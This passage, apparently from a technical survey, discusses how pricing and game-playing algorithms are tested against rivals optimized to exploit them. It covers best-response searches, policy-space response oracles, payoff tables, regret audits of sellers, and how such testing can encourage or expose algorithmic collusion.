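|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9 | 40 |
| 9 | 54 | 8 | 36 |
| 8 | 48 | 7 | 32 |
| 7 | 42 | 10 | 42 |

A search against a fixed background would choose 9. If the rival replies once and the artifact can't change again, 7 is best, because the rival then gains nothing by undercutting.

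Luo and colleagues applied this test to pricing programs that react to the previous period's prices. Because the tables were small, they could calculate a rival's best response to each program exactly. If several responses were equally good for the rival, they used the one worst for the program. They then averaged both sides' discounted profits over all possible starting prices. A program is exploitable if the rival's profit is high and its own is low. If both are low, the program competes but is hard to exploit, and if both are high, it colludes even with a rival optimized against it.

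For larger programs, the search for an opponent is only approximate, so it gives a lower bound on exploitability. The defended versions of KataGo resisted the attackers they had trained against but lost to new ones. A tester should report how much computing power the attack used, since an attack that fails after an hour is weaker evidence of robustness than one that fails after a month. The test also ends after one reply, so it can't show how the two owners' later searches would go.

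### Policy-space response oracles

A population method continues the process but keeps the earlier programs as opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a general version called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start with one program for each player.
2. Simulate every combination of the programs found so far and record the average payoffs in a table.
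3. Use the table to choose a mixture of programs for each player, for example a Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. For each player, search for a new program that does best against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
5. Add the new programs and return to step 2, until the search finds nothing that gains.

PSRO's behavior depends on the choice of mixture. If the mixture contains only the latest program, PSRO is the same as repeated best responses. If the mixture gives all earlier programs equal weight, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play.

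In the price game, both sellers can use the same list, which starts with a price of 10. The best response to 10 is 9, and the best response to 9 is 8. Once both are added, one equilibrium of the table is for both sellers to charge 8, so the next search adds 7. The only equilibrium in which both sellers use the same mixture is then the one from the theory of this game, which randomizes over 8, 9 and 10. No other price earns more against that mixture, so the process stops. Repeated best responses find the same four prices but cycle through them forever.

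In two-player games with finitely many strategies, PSRO with exact best responses and Nash mixtures always reaches an equilibrium. But in the worst case it must first find every possible strategy, which is impossible when the strategies are programs. Its payoff table also grows quickly. With K programs for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries, so 20 programs per player require 400 entries with two players and 160,000 with four. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make these methods more efficient.

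Lanctot and colleagues also introduced joint-policy correlation, which measures how much reward agents lose when paired with partners they did not train with. The experimenter repeats the same training several times. If D is the average reward with training partners and O is the average with partners from other runs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D. In their experiments, agents overfitted to their partners more severely when they could see less of their surroundings. The same calculation gives a loss of 81% for the Q-learning sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched, whose price index fell from 67% to 13%.

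To make agents more general, Lanctot and colleagues gave every program in the population a minimum share of the mixture, so an agent also has to cope with opponents that the equilibrium would leave out. As in *Digital Red Queen* and FAMOU, however, the older opponents don't change.

Language models can now do the search in step 4. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new program as readable code. One version used AlphaEvolve for the search. After 20 rounds, they tested the resulting mixtures of programs in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 handwritten programs that the search had not used.

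The AlphaEvolve version lost by about 25 points on average to its worst opponent, compared with 423 for standard PSRO with neural networks. It won by only 50 points on average across all 43 opponents, while a simpler search that rewrote losing programs won by 160 and lost by 38 to its worst opponent. The difference between losing by 25 and losing by 38 is within the variation between runs. Still, the result illustrates a tradeoff between being hard to exploit and exploiting weak opponents. For example, a player that picks its moves at random can't be exploited, but it also never takes advantage of a weak opponent.

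The 43 programs were themselves a fixed background. None of them was optimized against the new mixtures, so the worst loss is again only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Solving a table of existing programs

An owner who already has a list of plausible programs can use empirical game analysis to decide which to use. It simulates all pairings, fills in a payoff table and solves it, without searching for new programs. Ten programs in a symmetric two-player game need 55 pairings, which is practical even if each takes an hour.

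Suppose each seller in the price game can choose among three programs. Undercutter charges the best response to its rival's last price. Steady always charges 7. Enforcer charges 10 until its rival undercuts it, then charges 7 forever. Both sellers set prices at the same time, and Undercutter starts at 10. The table shows the long-run average profit of the program in each row.

| | Against Undercutter | Against Steady | Against Enforcer |
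|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutter | 42.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Steady | 42 | 35 | 35 |
| Enforcer | 42 | 35 | 50 |

There are two equilibria in which each seller picks a single program. If both use Undercutter, they earn 42.5 each, and buyers pay 8.5 on average. If both use Enforcer, they earn 50 each, and buyers pay 10.

These are equilibria only among the three programs in the table. A rival optimized against Undercutter could alternate between charging 9 when Undercutter charges 10 and charging 7 when Undercutter replies with 8, earning 48 on average. Adding this program to the table would destroy the first equilibrium. The second would survive, because Enforcer would punish the new program with a price of 7. Luo and colleagues encountered the same limitation when one untrained Q-learner upset the equilibrium among their UCB sellers.

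A payoff table is therefore most useful when the tester follows it with a best-response search. PSRO essentially repeats those two steps.

### Auditing sellers for regret

A regulator usually can't run competitors' pricing programs in a simulator. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed auditing a seller using its prices and sales instead. The audit estimates swap regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by replacing every use of one price with another. A seller whose regret stays high is passing up chances to undercut its rivals. The regulator doesn't need the source code, and any seller can pass by using a suitable learning algorithm, whatever its competitors do.

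The audit needs data on prices that the seller rarely charges. If there are k price levels up to a maximum of P, and the seller tries each price with probability at least α, the required number of rounds grows in proportion to

(kP / αr)² · log(k/δ).

With probability 1 − δ, the audit then passes sellers with regret up to r and fails those with regret above 2r. For ten prices up to 10, α = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the squared term alone is 400 million. The formula leaves out a constant and describes the worst case, so a real audit might need much less data. But halving the permitted regret requires four times as many rounds, and trying unprofitable prices costs the seller money.

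Some high prices can also pass the audit. The regulator often doesn't know a seller's costs, so the audit uses whatever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. Suppose both sellers in the price game charge 10 and sell five units each. With a unit cost of c, each earns 5(10 − c). A seller who cut its price to 9 would sell six units and earn 6(9 − c), a gain of 4 − c. The true cost in this game is zero, so the true regret is 4. But if the cost were 4, the regret would be zero and 10 would be a competitive price, so an auditor who saw only the prices would have to pass them.

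Hartline reports that the problem also appeared in a simulation with Q-learning sellers, whose prices looked like the competitive prices of sellers with higher costs. Reliable cost records would largely solve it. Auditing only for ordinary regret would miss more high prices.

### Which rivals to include and who can test them

A useful set of opponents would include existing systems, copies of the new system, and at least one rival optimized against it. The new system's owners can choose the first two groups today, but they can't know how well equipped a future rival will be. In 2019, Ware and colleagues also left open how widely people must use an old algorithm before newcomers have to protect it.

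Congestion control has at least some public guidance. Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* sets out the best practice of the Internet's main standards body as of 2025. Under this guidance, designers must consider how a new algorithm behaves among copies of itself and test it against the standard algorithms. Reviewers should also consider widely used algorithms that are not standards. The document encourages tests by several independent teams but sets no numerical limits on harm.

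Developers can deploy an algorithm without waiting for this review. CUBIC already carried a significant fraction of Internet connections before anyone submitted a draft specification in 2015, and Google deployed BBR widely without a standard. The review may still have some influence. Ware and colleagues report that BBRv3 must coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard, although all Google sites already use it.

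Testing a system against other firms' programs is harder when their code is private. Hennes and colleagues could include opponents' source code in the language model's prompt, but a firm rarely has its competitors' code. It could try to imitate their programs from observed behavior, but the imitation would be least reliable in situations that have never occurred. Market operators could run these tests more easily. A cloud provider could simulate many customers' spot-instance policies together if the customers agreed to submit them, and no customer would need to see another's code.

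Sharing pricing programs between competitors would be more troubling. It would make the tests more accurate, but it could also help the sellers settle on high prices and would bring them closer to the explicit coordination that competition law targets.

### Whether better testing makes collusion easier

Enforcer does well in every test that counts only the sellers' profits. If both sellers adopt it in place of Undercutter, each gains 7.5. In a best-response test, a rival that undercuts the price of 10 earns 54 once and at most 40 in each later round, so it gains nothing by undercutting if its discount factor is at least 2/7. A thorough search by either owner would therefore favor Enforcer, which raises the price buyers pay from 8.5 to 10.

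Freezing the artifact also makes the threat stronger than it might be in practice. After its rival undercuts it, Enforcer keeps charging 7 even when the rival charges 10 and a price of 9 would earn more, but a real owner might reprogram it. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among their pretrained pairs, yet some of their Q-learning programs still colluded with opponents optimized against them. UCB programs colluded with their training partners but were often exploitable, so a best-response test would tend to discourage owners from choosing them.

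Testing can lower prices too. For the Q-learning sellers in the 2026 audit, a best-response test would give an owner a reason to switch programs. Better testing probably eliminates collusion only when it depends on nobody looking for a better reply.

The evaluator has to measure what buyers pay to detect the second kind, and a seller has little reason to include that measurement. A regret audit with reliable cost data would detect two Enforcers, since each would have a regret of 4. Regret is calculated as if the rival's price were fixed. This assumption misleads an owner who wants to predict profits, but it is useful to a regulator because sellers that act on it keep undercutting each other.
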